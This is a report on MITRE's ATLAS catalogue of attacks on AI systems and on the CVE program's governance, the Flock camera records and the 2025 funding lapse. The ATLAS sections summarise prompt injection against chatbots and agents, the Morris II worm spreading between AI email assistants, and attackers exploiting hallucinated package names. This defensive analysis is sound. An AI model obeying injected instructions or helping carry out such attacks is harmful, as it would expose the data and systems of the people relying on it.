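Of ten cases with a clear origin, three are real incidents and seven are exercises. The real incidents are the Shanghai fraud, Tay and ShadowRay. Tay was a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users fed it so much abuse that the company withdrew it within about a day. ShadowRay was a campaign against Ray, software that companies use to run AI workloads. Ray lacked a permission check, and security scans didn't cover this gap because it was disputed whether it was a vulnerability or an intended feature. Attackers exploited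 the gap for seven months to steal data and mine cryptocurrency, and Colter and colleagues put the cost of the hijacked computing at almost $1 billion.

The seven exercises are the four OpenClaw cases, the attack on Microsoft's cloud model, a bypass of Cylance's antivirus software, and Morris II, an experimental worm that spread between AI email assistants. These ten entries are among the best known and most recent rather than a random sample, so the proportion across the whole catalogue could be quite different.

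MITRE (2023) openly described ATLAS as based on "real-world attack observations and realistic demonstrations". Others sometimes leave out the demonstrations. CyberDefenders, for instance, calls the case studies real attacks on real systems, although its opening example is Microsoft testing its own model.

A successful exercise shows that an attack can work, but it is weak evidence that criminals will use it, because they may have an easier way to get the same data. Researchers also choose targets for reasons such as novelty, publicity or access to the software, so popular new products like OpenClaw probably get more attention than a bank's old fraud-detection model.

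A catalogue that included only attacks with real victims would be of little use for a technology this new. Demonstrations sometimes precede real attacks, as the OCCULT team's LameHug-like prototype did. ATT&CK is based more firmly on observed attacks. Its October 2026 release includes 182 hacking groups and 61 campaigns, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). But people have been investigating network intrusions for decades, and the victim of an attack on an AI system may not notice it.

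Since September 2025, MITRE has also rated the maturity of each technique. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used in a real attack. Users can filter the matrix by these ratings, which is probably the best way to deal with the mixed evidence, because an agency with little time can start with the techniques attackers have already used.

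### Who works on Secure AI

Much of the new material came from the Secure AI project, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) launched on 11 June 2024. The center was then part of MITRE Engenuity and privately funded, so Secure AI did not follow the usual FFRDC pattern.

Sixteen organizations took part in the first phase. Sundar (2025) announced a second phase in May 2025. It also had 16 participants and finished with the April 2026 updates to ATLAS. Ten organizations took part in both phases, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and Verizon. Lloyds Banking Group, Siemens and National Australia Bank were among those that joined for the second.

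Most of the participants are security firms or large companies that use AI, so they are well placed to see attacks on their own and their customers' systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are on neither list, although they are best placed to see attacks on the leading hosted models. A bank might notice that its chatbot had leaked an account number, but only the model's developer could check whether someone had tried the same request on other customers' chatbots.

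According to Cunningham and Dotter, the second phase produced more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. It also produced the maturity filter and a searchable map of how the entries relate. MITRE plans to use the map as the source for its own AI agent. The OpenClaw analysis was the first of a new series of rapid reports.

The project team also wrote scripts to imitate attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organization's chatbot. MITRE planned to release the code and connect it to Caldera, its free tool for simulating intruders. This could make ATLAS more useful to a small agency, whose staff might understand a description of an attack but not know how to test for it safely.

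### Sharing incidents in confidence

A company that has suffered an attack may not want to appear in a public case study. In October 2024, MITRE (2024) launched AI Incident Sharing to collect confidential reports of attacks and accidents. Anyone can submit a report through a public website, and MITRE then considers the person's organization for membership of a "trusted community" that receives anonymized data from other reports. IT Brew (2024) described this as an exchange in which organizations share their own incidents to learn about those of others.

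Colter and colleagues wanted reports to cover the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the problem. They based the format on STIX, a standard for describing cyberattacks in a form that different organizations' software can read. MITRE receives the reports under a data-sharing agreement and keeps them in a protected database. It can remove identifying details before passing anything on.

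Suppose an agency finds that its chatbot reveals personnel records and reports this to MITRE. A second agency using the same model could benefit from the report, but only if it belonged to the trusted community and the anonymized report still named the model. MITRE does not specify in its announcement which details it removes. Removing the model's name would protect the developer and perhaps the first agency, but would leave the second with little information it could use.

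MITRE compares the incident-sharing program to CVE and to ASIAS, an aviation safety database. The comparison with CVE is loose, since a CVE record is public and identifies the vulnerable product. Incident sharing may still be better for an organization that would otherwise report nothing.

It is unclear how many organizations have used the program. MITRE gave no figures at the launch, and Cunningham and Dotter's account of Secure AI in 2026 does not mention the program. Liaghati and Baker reported in 2024 that more than 150 organizations were "engaged" in ATLAS, which could mean anything from submitting an attack to consulting the matrix. Their slides showed only a "notional" dashboard of trends that the reports might later reveal. MITRE was still inviting submissions in February 2026.

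The second agency might get more help from another MITRE project, the AI Risk Database, which is meant for discovering vulnerabilities in publicly available models. In 2024 its developers were looking for people to try a new submission system. They also planned to connect the database to Dioptra, NIST's software for testing AI, so that users could check reported results themselves. That would address a weakness in ATLAS, whose readers mostly have to take case studies on trust. The connection would be less useful for hosted models, whose versions are hidden.

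### How common and how serious the attacks are

ATLAS gives an agency choosing between defenses little help in working out which attacks are most common or do the most damage. In the OpenClaw report, MITRE proposes using the maturity ratings as a "proxy for real-world likelihood". That is better than having no estimate, but a single successful criminal attack is enough to make a technique "realized", and a technique that many attackers have used could remain "demonstrated" if nobody has reported those attacks.

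MITRE also suggests focusing on the techniques that appeared most often across its OpenClaw investigations, such as prompt injection. All four cases came from researchers, so the counts mainly reflect what researchers were trying in early 2026, not how often attacks occur. They could still be a sensible basis for choosing defenses, because a weakness that several teams found independently within two weeks is probably not hard to find.

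A company with records of its users' activity can do better. Anthropic examined accounts that its safeguards and investigators had identified in a period ending in March 2026. It counted 13,873 actions, matched them to 482 techniques and gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100. Anthropic used ATT&CK rather than ATLAS, presumably because most of these people were using AI to attack other systems. The figures leave out anyone Anthropic failed to catch and anyone who used another company's model.

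The lack of severity scores is harder to fix, and MITRE has a reasonable excuse for omitting them. The harm from prompt injection depends almost entirely on what the AI system can do. It may produce a rude reply from a chatbot that answers questions about travel policy, but it could lead to a large theft if an agent has access to a payroll system. A single score for the technique would mislead the owners of both systems. The case studies could still record losses more consistently, since the Shanghai and ShadowRay entries show that estimates are sometimes available. Incident sharing might eventually supply some of the missing data on frequency, if enough organizations report and MITRE publishes the totals.

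### Keeping up with AI agents

ATLAS was slow to cover agents. MITRE added the first large set of techniques for them in autumn 2025, after Zenity had presented attacks on agents at security conferences such as Black Hat. An older entry, "LLM Plugin Compromise", already covered attacks through the tools that a language model can operate. MITRE renamed it "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in the same release.

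MITRE has since become much faster. It published its OpenClaw analysis, which identified seven new techniques, on 9 February 2026, six days after the most recent of the four cases. A year or two earlier, those techniques might have waited months for the next major update. Complaints about slowness from before 2026 are therefore largely out of date.

Six days is not long to establish what happened, let alone find a remedy. Such speed still suits a catalogue of attacks better than a mandatory standard, because defenders can easily ignore a doubtful technique and MITRE can correct it the following month. Missing mitigations are a more serious problem than doubtful techniques, because attackers can read the catalogue too.

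### Harm without an attacker

ATLAS covers only cases where someone is trying to do harm. If the pharmacy's chatbot gave an honest customer the wrong dose, or an agent misunderstood a request to tidy a folder and deleted a year of records, the flaw could be serious, but there would be no attacker whose tactics MITRE could list. If an outsider had tricked the agent into deleting the same records, ATLAS's technique for destroying data through an agent's tools would apply.

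One ATLAS case study covers language models' tendency to sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. This is normally just a mistake, but ATLAS includes it because an attacker could publish a malicious package under the invented name, with no change in the model's behavior.

ATLAS is limited to attacks partly by design. Liaghati and Baker's slides list security as one of seven parts of AI assurance, and MITRE's assurance work deals with the others. Accidents would also fit poorly in a matrix of attackers' goals, because they have no attacker. MITRE's incident-sharing program does accept accidents, so the deleted records could be reported there, but the report would go into a protected database and the public catalogue would still cover only attacks. Someone who relied on ATLAS alone could conclude that an AI system was well defended without checking whether it did its task well.

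### Whether ATLAS helps its users

Evidence that ATLAS makes systems safer consists mainly of its users' opinions. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, recommends that its readers assess ATLAS for their own work. In its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise". This is plausible and probably the strongest case for the catalogue, since engineers who use the same name for an attack can at least compare what they know about it.

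OpenClaw's maintainers, whose product MITRE had criticized, have also adopted ATLAS and use its terms to look for weaknesses. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* is a draft analysis of threats to the agent, its connections to messaging apps and its registry of add-ons. The maintainers invite outsiders to propose attacks and defenses. The document shows that the catalogue is practical enough for a volunteer project, but not that ATLAS helped the maintainers find more problems. A fair test would give the same AI system to several teams, let only some of them use ATLAS, and compare the flaws they found.

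Someone who already has OpenClaw installed needs to know which versions are dangerous and whether a safe one is available. A technique's name doesn't include that information. In its report on the four OpenClaw cases, MITRE linked only the one-click attack to a vulnerability with a public number, CVE-2026-25253.

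## How the CVE program names and publishes vulnerabilities

Vulnerability databases, news reports and security software all use the number CVE-2026-25253 for the bug behind the one-click attack on OpenClaw, so someone who has OpenClaw installed can look it up in any of them. Before CVE numbers were introduced in 1999, even experts struggled to tell whether two warnings were about the same bug.

### One bug under twelve names

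In the late 1990s, MITRE's security staff were trying to combine the results of several products that protected its network. Some were scanners, which check computers for known vulnerabilities, and others were intrusion detection systems, which raise an alarm at signs of an attack. Each product had its own list of vulnerabilities and its own names for them.

*Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) gives the example of a 1991 bug in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. The bug was "nfs-guess" in one database and "NFS file handle guessing check" in a scanner, while CERT/CC covered it along with other bugs in "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Staff had to read the descriptions to match them up. They also couldn't tell how many NFS vulnerabilities existed, since one database returned 20 entries and another four.

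*The Vulnerabilities of Developing on the Net* (Martin, 2001) lists 12 names that 12 organizations used for another bug, in a web server program called phf. Purdue University's database called it "http_escshellcmd", and the Bugtraq mailing list called it "PHF Attacks - Fun and games for the whole family". Matching 12 organizations' lists with one another takes 66 comparisons, one for each pair, while matching each list to a shared one takes only 12.

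Mann and Christey proposed a plain list because experts did not agree on how to classify vulnerabilities. They pointed out that chemists had a list of 33 elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev's periodic table. CVE would link databases "and nothing more". Martin adds that CVE was also limited in this way because security companies would be more willing to adopt a list that did not compete with their products.

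MITRE published the CVE list in September 1999, and security companies immediately announced compatible products, according to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000). The phf bug received the name CVE-1999-0067. By March 2001, 29 organizations were building nearly 50 products or services that used CVE names.

### Who decides what

At first, an editorial board of outside experts discussed every entry. Most of the work now falls to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organizations that may assign identifiers within an agreed scope, such as their own products. The CVE Foundation, which has a stake in how people see the program's governance, says the Board was a little-used advisory council until it took on active oversight and helped recruit more CNAs. There were 23 CNAs in 2016, 453 by April 2025 and more than 550 by October 2026.

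The table combines the CVE Program's description of its structure with the powers in its current rules.

| Role | Who holds it | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | CISA | How much federal money to put into the program |
| CVE Board | Experts from companies, government and elsewhere | Strategy, the rules, exceptions to them, and whether to remove a CNA |
| Secretariat | MITRE | Final approval of a CNA's scope, unless a dispute goes to the Board; it also runs the infrastructure |
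| Top-Level Roots | CISA and MITRE | Extra rules for the CNAs under them, and disputes that lower levels cannot settle |
| Roots | Google, Red Hat, Japan's JPCERT/CC and others | Whether a publicly known bug is a vulnerability if the responsible CNA does not assign a number |
| CNAs | More than 550 suppliers, researchers and coordinators | Whether a bug in their scope is a vulnerability, and what its record contains |
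| CNAs of last resort | MITRE, Red Hat and CISA's industrial control team | The same, for products no other CNA covers or when a Root tells them to step in |

CISA has been a Top-Level Root since September 2020, when it took charge of the CNAs for industrial control systems and medical devices (CISA, 2020). The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is a Root and wants to become a Top-Level Root, according to GovExec (2026). About a fifth of CNAs are European.

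MITRE holds three of these roles. As a Top-Level Root, it can decide that a supplier was wrong to refuse a number, then direct its own last-resort team to assign one. Minutes from the CVE Board describe last-resort CNAs as the "technical arm" of a Root, separate from governance, but also record that the program needs clearer procedures for them. Suppliers also have a say in the rules. The August minutes of the CVE Board (2026) list members from Microsoft, Red Hat and Broadcom, as well as from CISA, NIST and MITRE.

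### When two bugs get two numbers

The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August. Its definition of a vulnerability covers exploitable weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, as well as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. CNAs should still reject anything that has no effect on security.

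If a supplier says its own product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. Insecure default settings usually count as vulnerabilities, especially if they would surprise the user. Being open to physical attack usually doesn't count, unless the product has a feature meant to stop such attacks. For example, if a phone is designed to erase its data after ten wrong passwords and a thief can get around this, the phone has a vulnerability.

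Whether two bugs get separate numbers depends mainly on whether engineers can fix one without fixing the other. If the second bug occurs only when the first does, they share a number. When forty products contain the same faulty library, one number covers all forty, so customers of different companies can see that they have the same problem. If forty companies each make the same mistake in their own code, each product gets its own number.

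Under the rules, a CNA that isn't sure whether engineers can fix two bugs separately should assign one number, but if it isn't sure whether two products share code, it should assign two. If it can't tell whether something is a vulnerability after a reasonable effort, it should assign a number anyway so that people can discuss the problem.

### From a researcher's report to a public record

Flock Safety makes cameras that read license plates, mostly for American police forces. Security researcher Jon Gaines found vulnerabilities in its products in late 2024 and began reporting them to the company in February 2025, according to SimeonOnSecurity (2026).

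Flock was not yet a CNA, so MITRE was responsible for numbering the bugs. The CVE Program's *MITRE Corporation* page gives MITRE's scope as all vulnerabilities that no other listed CNA covers. MITRE prefers the supplier to request the number, but accepts a request from the finder if the supplier is unwilling or unreachable. The requester has to identify the affected product, categorize the problem and state a good-faith belief that it is new and valid. MITRE then checks the evidence "to the extent practical". It leaves coordinating the disclosure to the finder and the supplier.

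MITRE reserved a number for one of the bugs on 10 May 2025, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-47824* (2025). A reserved number has no public details yet, but the finder and supplier can use it in the notices they are preparing. Gaines published his findings on 19 June, judging by the links in GCVE's (2025) copy of the record, and MITRE published the record on 27 June. The findings had to be public by then, because a CVE record must link to at least one other public source about the vulnerability.

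According to the record's one-sentence description, Flock's license plate readers with firmware up to version 2.2 stored code without encrypting it. MITRE classified this as CWE-312, storing sensitive information in readable form. Under the current rules, a record must include a description in English, at least one product that is or may be affected, and the type or cause of the vulnerability if the CNA can determine it. The CNA should also list fixed versions, but it should assign a CVE number whether or not a fix exists, so a customer may look up a record and find a vulnerability that has no fix.

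Some records contain less usable information. In October 2025, MITRE published *CVE-2025-59409* (2025), a record about login details left readable in the software of two Flock models. Its description names both models, but the separate fields for supplier, product and version all contain "n/a". The rules allow a description to supply information missing from the fields, but a program that searches for bugs by supplier would probably miss this one. MITRE says its last-resort team generally prioritizes covering more vulnerabilities over adding detail, partly because researching someone else's product takes an outsider substantial resources.

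### The right to assign and the right to object

The CNA whose scope fits a bug best, usually the supplier, has a "right of first refusal" to assign its number, so Flock would have had the first chance to number these bugs if it had been a CNA in 2025. When a bug is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a Root must decide whether the bug is a vulnerability and, if it is, find another CNA to assign a number within a further 72 hours. A supplier that learns of a bug in someone else's library must let the library's maker assign the number, if the maker is a CNA.

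When a bug is still private and the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) says it isn't a vulnerability, the person who reported it has to open a dispute. MITRE says this commonly happens with suppliers that have a "bug bar", meaning they assign CVE IDs only to bugs above a certain level of risk. Anyone can also object to a published record. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, the objection goes first to the responsible CNA, then up through its Root and Top-Level Root to a Council of Roots. If the objection is valid but the CNA won't change the record, a CNA of last resort marks it "disputed".

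The process can overturn a supplier's decision. In one case in the CVE Board's minutes, a CNA complained on a researcher's behalf about how a supplier had handled a report. MITRE, as Top-Level Root, put the two in touch, and the complaining CNA eventually published the record itself. Plugin Vulnerabilities (2023), a WordPress security service, had less success when it turned to the process over a record that lacked the details needed to check whether a plugin had ever been vulnerable. It called the process broken.

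Disputed records are rare. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* found 126 among 31,103 records for 2023. The program had rejected another 603, but 517 of those were CVE numbers that nobody had published. These figures don't count people who gave up before opening a dispute.

### Severity, affected products and exploitation

Both Flock records have the same weakness type, CWE-312, but very different severity scores. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the unencrypted code at 2.0 out of 10 (low) in *CVE-2025-47824* (2025) and the exposed login details at 7.5 (high) in *CVE-2025-59409* (2025). The identifiers don't indicate this difference, and MITRE can name a bug without scoring it first.

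A severity score estimates how much harm a bug could do and how easy it is to exploit, but not whether attackers are actually exploiting it. CISA tracks that separately in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. An organization also needs product data in a standard format so its software can compare the affected versions with the ones it has installed. All of this information is labelled with the CVE number, but much of it comes from outside the CVE program.

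For years, most organizations relied on NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) for scores and product data. NIST calls this work "enrichment" and aimed to do it for every CVE record, but it developed a large backlog in early 2024 and never cleared it. According to NIST (2026), CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Runtime, a technology newsletter, also reported a sharp rise in vulnerability reports driven by AI. NIST enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

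On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE record in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It now gives priority to three groups, which Runtime lists as vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting, those in software the federal government uses, and those in software that meets a federal definition of "critical". Others still appear in the NVD, labelled "lowest priority". NIST also moved backlogged records from before March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment, which it will do when it has the resources.

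Runtime reported this as a change to the CVE program, but CNAs continued to assign numbers as before. As a result, more bugs now have a CVE number but little other information. A small hospital that prioritizes repairs by NVD score may find no score for a bug in its less common software, and could easily assume, wrongly, that the bug is harmless.

NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has already supplied one, which saves work but removes a second opinion. CNAs were already adding more of the data themselves. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) recognized 261 of them for doing so in May, probably about half of all CNAs at the time. CISA also adds data through its Vulnrichment project and wants to let more organizations contribute to records that other CNAs have published.

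### Whether disclosure speeds up patching

The case for publishing vulnerabilities partly depends on whether it makes suppliers act faster. The best-known evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, and statistically modelled how long suppliers took to release patches. Disclosure made a still-unpatched bug nearly two and a half times as likely to be patched on a given day. A second public dataset gave consistent results.

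That ratio does not mean that patches arrived in less than half the time. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, estimated that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Suppliers responded more slowly to bugs that had not gone through CERT/CC. The 2006 paper suggests that this might reflect CERT/CC's closer contact with suppliers and the value of its analysis, which is some evidence that a good coordinator speeds up suppliers' responses.

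Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed data from the project covering 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed bugs went unpatched for longer. The post suggests that finders may have kept the most serious bugs private and suppliers fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that private disclosure made patches take 35% longer, or 63% longer in a revised model. These estimates depend on how well the model adjusts for differences between the bugs, because researchers did not choose at random which ones to disclose publicly.

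This conclusion appears backwards. In the type of model he used, a positive effect means the patch comes sooner, and the average effect he calculated for private disclosure is positive. Unless he mislabeled the variable, his results suggest faster patching after private disclosure. He also says the model fits the data poorly, so it is weak evidence for either conclusion.

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared bugs that affected different numbers of suppliers and found that a supplier's patching time was related to whether its rivals had the same bug and whether companies in other markets did. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues had found that open-source suppliers patched faster, but *Is open source security a myth*, a study of 17 widely used software packages, found no significant difference.

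On balance, the research suggests that publicity puts useful pressure on suppliers. However, the evidence is old and comes from a time when customers mostly installed patches themselves. It also measures the effect of making a bug public, which people can do without a CVE number. None of these studies compares bugs that had a CVE number with similar bugs that did not.

### Suppliers that number their own flaws

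Flock became a CNA in October 2026, so it can assign CVE numbers and scores to bugs in its own cameras. Chris Castaldo, its chief information security officer, said this would let the company respond to researchers faster and give customers one trusted source (Kapko, 2026, *Flock can now issue CVEs for its own products*). Zach Edwards, a security and privacy researcher, said CNAs like Flock are "essentially grading their own homework".

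A supplier has an interest in having fewer and milder vulnerabilities on record. It could decide that a report doesn't describe a vulnerability, or describe the vulnerability vaguely and give it a low score. Flock has already played down several bugs that researchers found in 2025, which it considered not to be material because an attacker would need physical access to the device. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, replied that "these cameras sit on poles on public streets". The CVE rules give Flock some support, since they generally exclude physical attacks, except those that defeat a protection the product is supposed to have.

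Moussouris does not object to suppliers being CNAs. They know the code, can confirm a flaw and match it to the affected versions and the fix. An outsider's record can be less complete, as the "n/a" fields in MITRE's record of the Flock login details show. She is more worried about suppliers that lack the skill or maturity to assess their own flaws. She is also concerned that Flock's disclosure policy lets the company withhold publication if it decides that disclosure would endanger the police or the public.

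The program's main safeguard is that a supplier has the right to go first but no veto. If Gaines published another bug and Flock ignored it, a Root would have to consider it after 72 hours. Flock's policy can't exempt Flock from the CVE rules. Since August 2026, those rules have required every CNA to offer a way to request a number without terms that interfere with assigning and publishing it. A CNA that doesn't offer this loses its right to go first. The Board can remove a CNA for serious or repeated violations.

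These safeguards work best when someone outside the company knows about the bug. If Flock's own engineers find one, the only rule is that Flock "should" disclose it if it could cause significant harm or if customers need to act. Nobody else would be able to complain. Flock's policy also forbids outsiders from attempting physical attacks or testing cameras that customers are using, although Edwards expects some researchers to keep publishing findings without involving the company.

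Severity scores have weaker protection than CVE numbers. Before April 2026, NIST would have added its own score to Flock's once it reached the record. Now it will usually do so only if someone asks. A police department that sees a low score may have no reason to ask, even though it could be at risk.

It is too early to tell how Flock will use its new authority. Moussouris would judge Flock by whether its records give cities, police departments and the public enough accurate detail to track risks by product version. The Board could remove Flock if it did the job badly, but a last-resort CNA would have to go back to describing bugs in cameras it did not build.

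## The 2025 funding lapse and the dispute over who should run CVE

MITRE's last-resort team and the computers through which every CNA publishes its records depend on a contract between MITRE and CISA. In April 2025, CISA extended that contract about a day before it would have run out. CVE never stopped working, but the scare started a dispute over who should pay for the program and control it.

### Two days in April

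On Tuesday 15 April 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum wrote to the CVE Board that MITRE's CVE contract was about to end. He warned that a break in service would damage national vulnerability databases, security products, incident response and "all manner of critical infrastructure" (quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract*). The letter leaked almost immediately. In *CVE Marches On* (2025), board member Tod Beardsley says he heard about it in roughly a dozen group chats before he saw the email.

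People had good reason to believe the warning. The Trump administration's cost-cutting office had recently cancelled more than $28 million of MITRE's contracts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*. CISA had also ended several contracts or let them lapse, and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem wanted to shrink the agency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*. ThreatDown, a security company's blog, quotes a CISA spokesperson who initially said the contract "will lapse after April 16th" and that the agency was "urgently working" to keep the service going.

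Ferhat Dikbiyik of the security company Black Kite told CyberScoop that removing MITRE would leave "chaos". Tim Peck of Securonix, another security company, expected slower disclosure to give attackers more time to exploit bugs before anyone could respond.

That night, CISA exercised an option to extend the contract by 11 months, and it announced the extension on Wednesday morning. Both sides had already agreed to the option's terms, so CISA only had to decide to use it. At the Board's regular meeting that afternoon, representatives of CISA and MITRE repeatedly assured members that the program would continue.

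CISA later blamed a "broad internal contracting review" for a brief delay in the renewal, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). This may well be true, but the spokesperson's first statement suggests that at least part of the agency expected the contract to run out.

### What the contract pays for

The 11-month option used up the time left on CISA's 2024 order with MITRE. The order was worth up to $57.8 million and covered other work besides CVE. For CVE, the contract funded the website and about a dozen analysts, according to The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo*. Board members asked for the exact terms, the list of work and the payments, but had received no answer by September 2025.

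In the six months to mid-September 2025, American taxes paid for about 2,264 of nearly 23,500 new CVE records, or 9.6%, including 146 that CISA contributed directly. About 300 other organizations around the world contributed records voluntarily during that time. Several Board members, who spoke to The Record anonymously, argued that the US government was therefore one contributor among 470 and had never led the program.

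The program depends on MITRE more than the share of records suggests. A software company can describe its own bugs without federal money, but it still needs the central system to reserve numbers and publish records. The last-resort team also serves people who can't get a number elsewhere. MITRE reserved a number for one of Jon Gaines's Flock camera bugs on 10 May 2025, less than four weeks after the contract was due to end. If the contract had ended, Gaines would probably have struggled to get a number.

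### The CVE Foundation and rival systems

A group of Board members announced the CVE Foundation on 16 April, a few hours before CISA confirmed the extension. The letter prompted the announcement, but they had been planning for a year to move CVE to a dedicated non-profit. They said that depending on a single government raised doubts about the program's sustainability and neutrality. Kent Landfield, one of the Foundation's officers, said CVE was "too important to be vulnerable itself".

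On 23 April, CISA's acting cybersecurity chief, Matt Hartman, said the agency was "very open to reevaluating the strategy" for supporting CVE. The CVE Foundation (2025) met CISA the next day and called the talks "positive and encouraging". Minutes from the CVE Program (2025) for 28 May record that stable funding had become a top concern among CNAs, and that the program had scheduled a session to answer their questions about it.

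The Foundation may have found the money to take over. A post on a public mailing list, *CISA vision for the CVE program*, claims that the Foundation had more than enough funds committed for the following year to keep the program running as it was. The writer takes part in CVE working groups and clearly favors the Foundation, so the post is weaker evidence than financial accounts would be.

Others prepared for CVE to shut down or shrink. Luxembourg's Computer Incident Response Center was developing the Global CVE Allocation System (GCVE), which lets organizations assign identifiers without a central authority and is designed to be compatible with existing CVE entries. The security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that it could keep assigning them if the system faltered, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026).

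CSO Online also lists a new European system among the responses to the scare. ENISA, the EU agency, runs the European Vulnerability Database, but Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, who heads the agency's vulnerability services, said in August 2026 that it relies on CVE identifiers and does not compete with them. The database gives Europe a place to publish its own vulnerability information, but ENISA would need another source of identifiers if CVE shut down.

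### CISA claims the lead

By September 2025, CISA had taken a firmer position. In *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, Nick Andersen, its executive assistant director for cybersecurity, wrote that leadership of CVE "belongs to this agency". He argued that national cyber defense requires a government-led system for identifying vulnerabilities, and that breaking up or privatizing CVE would put American lives at risk.

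In a two-page plan, CISA (2025) argued that software companies have a conflict of interest, because telling customers about vulnerabilities can be costly and embarrassing. If those companies also paid for CVE, they could use their contributions to influence it. CISA also argued that because critical infrastructure depends on software, it needs the kind of government accountability that cars, aircraft and medicines have.

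CISA promised to keep CVE data free, look into other sources of funding, and give more of a voice to foreign governments, researchers and open-source developers. It also reported some progress in making CVE records more complete. In August 2025, 79.9% of the CNAs that had published in the previous six months included severity scores and weakness types, up 9.4 percentage points in a year.

The Foundation replied that CISA's plan supported its own vision of a non-profit charity and that the two had "compatible goals". That reading is generous, since CISA rejects privatization in the plan and warns that other arrangements can be unstable. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck thought CISA might be preparing to replace MITRE as the program's secretariat, but MITRE was still operating CVE in the summer of 2026.

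### A contract the Board has not seen

The 11-month extension was due to end in March 2026, and many people expected another scare. At its January meeting, the CVE Board heard that there was "no funding cliff in March" and that plans extended well beyond that month. A member again asked to see MITRE's contract with CISA, but MITRE, as secretariat, said it could not provide the contract.

In March, CSO Online reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Its sources said CVE had moved from the optional part of CISA's budget to a protected line. Pete Allor, a Board member and co-founder of the Foundation, understood that CVE had previously competed with other projects for leftover money. He called the new arrangement "a huge change". Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, confirmed only that the program was "fully funded".

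The contract's price and end date are not public. A person close to the program called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". MITRE cited legal protections when it declined to share the document with the Board, and a freedom of information request had gone unanswered. Allor wanted to know how CISA would measure whether the program was serving the public, and said the answer "can't be secret".

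This also shows how little power the Board has in practice. The program's rules make the Board responsible for strategy, but CSO Online describes it as largely advisory and says MITRE makes the final decisions about operations. Because the Board cannot see what MITRE has agreed to do, or for how much, it cannot easily tell whether MITRE is doing it.

The better funding led the Foundation to reconsider its plans. "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?" Allor said. European concerns were harder to settle because they involved control as well as money. According to CSO Online's source, some Europeans did not want their systems to depend directly on something the US government funds. People had reportedly begun discussing changing the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA-managed identifier instead of CVE.

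### The attempt to put CVE into law

Congress has authorized CISA to run a program like CVE but has never specifically directed it to do so. Moira Bergen, who leads cyber policy for the Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee, said the lack of a specific mandate makes it harder to hold the agency accountable, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026). In June 2026, Democratic Representatives Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill that would give CISA this task.

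Under the amendment, CISA would become the program's operating authority, not just its sponsor. Beardsley (runZero, 2026) calls this probably the most significant change. A new 15-member board would set policy. Up to seven members would have permanent seats, including CISA, NIST and the Top-Level Roots, so ENISA could gain a permanent seat if it becomes a Top-Level Root. CISA's director would appoint the other members after considering outside recommendations, and could remove them only for specific reasons such as neglect of duty. At least five of the first members would have to come from the existing Board, which has 24 members including three liaisons.

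CISA and NIST would also have to write a joint ten-year plan for CVE and the National Vulnerability Database. Money for CVE would remain available until CISA spent it, instead of expiring at the end of a financial year, and CISA could accept voluntary contributions from abroad. These provisions would make funding more secure, but they would not have prevented the events of April 2025, when CISA was late in using a contract option it already had. Even if a law required CISA to maintain the service, the contract would still have to be signed on time.

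Beardsley wanted the Board to have real authority to make MITRE improve the website and the records, and thought an end to indefinite terms would be healthy, though it might cost him his own seat. But he feared that making CVE explicitly part of the US government would push other countries to build their own systems. He added that this outcome was not inevitable, since foreign scientists cooperate happily with NASA.

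CISA welcomed formal recognition but did not welcome detailed instructions. Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose office helps oversee CVE, said the program might need leaders with AI expertise and that narrow rules on board membership could make it harder to appoint them. Board members had made a similar complaint in January about a congressional committee's draft language. As far as they knew, nobody had consulted the people running the program.

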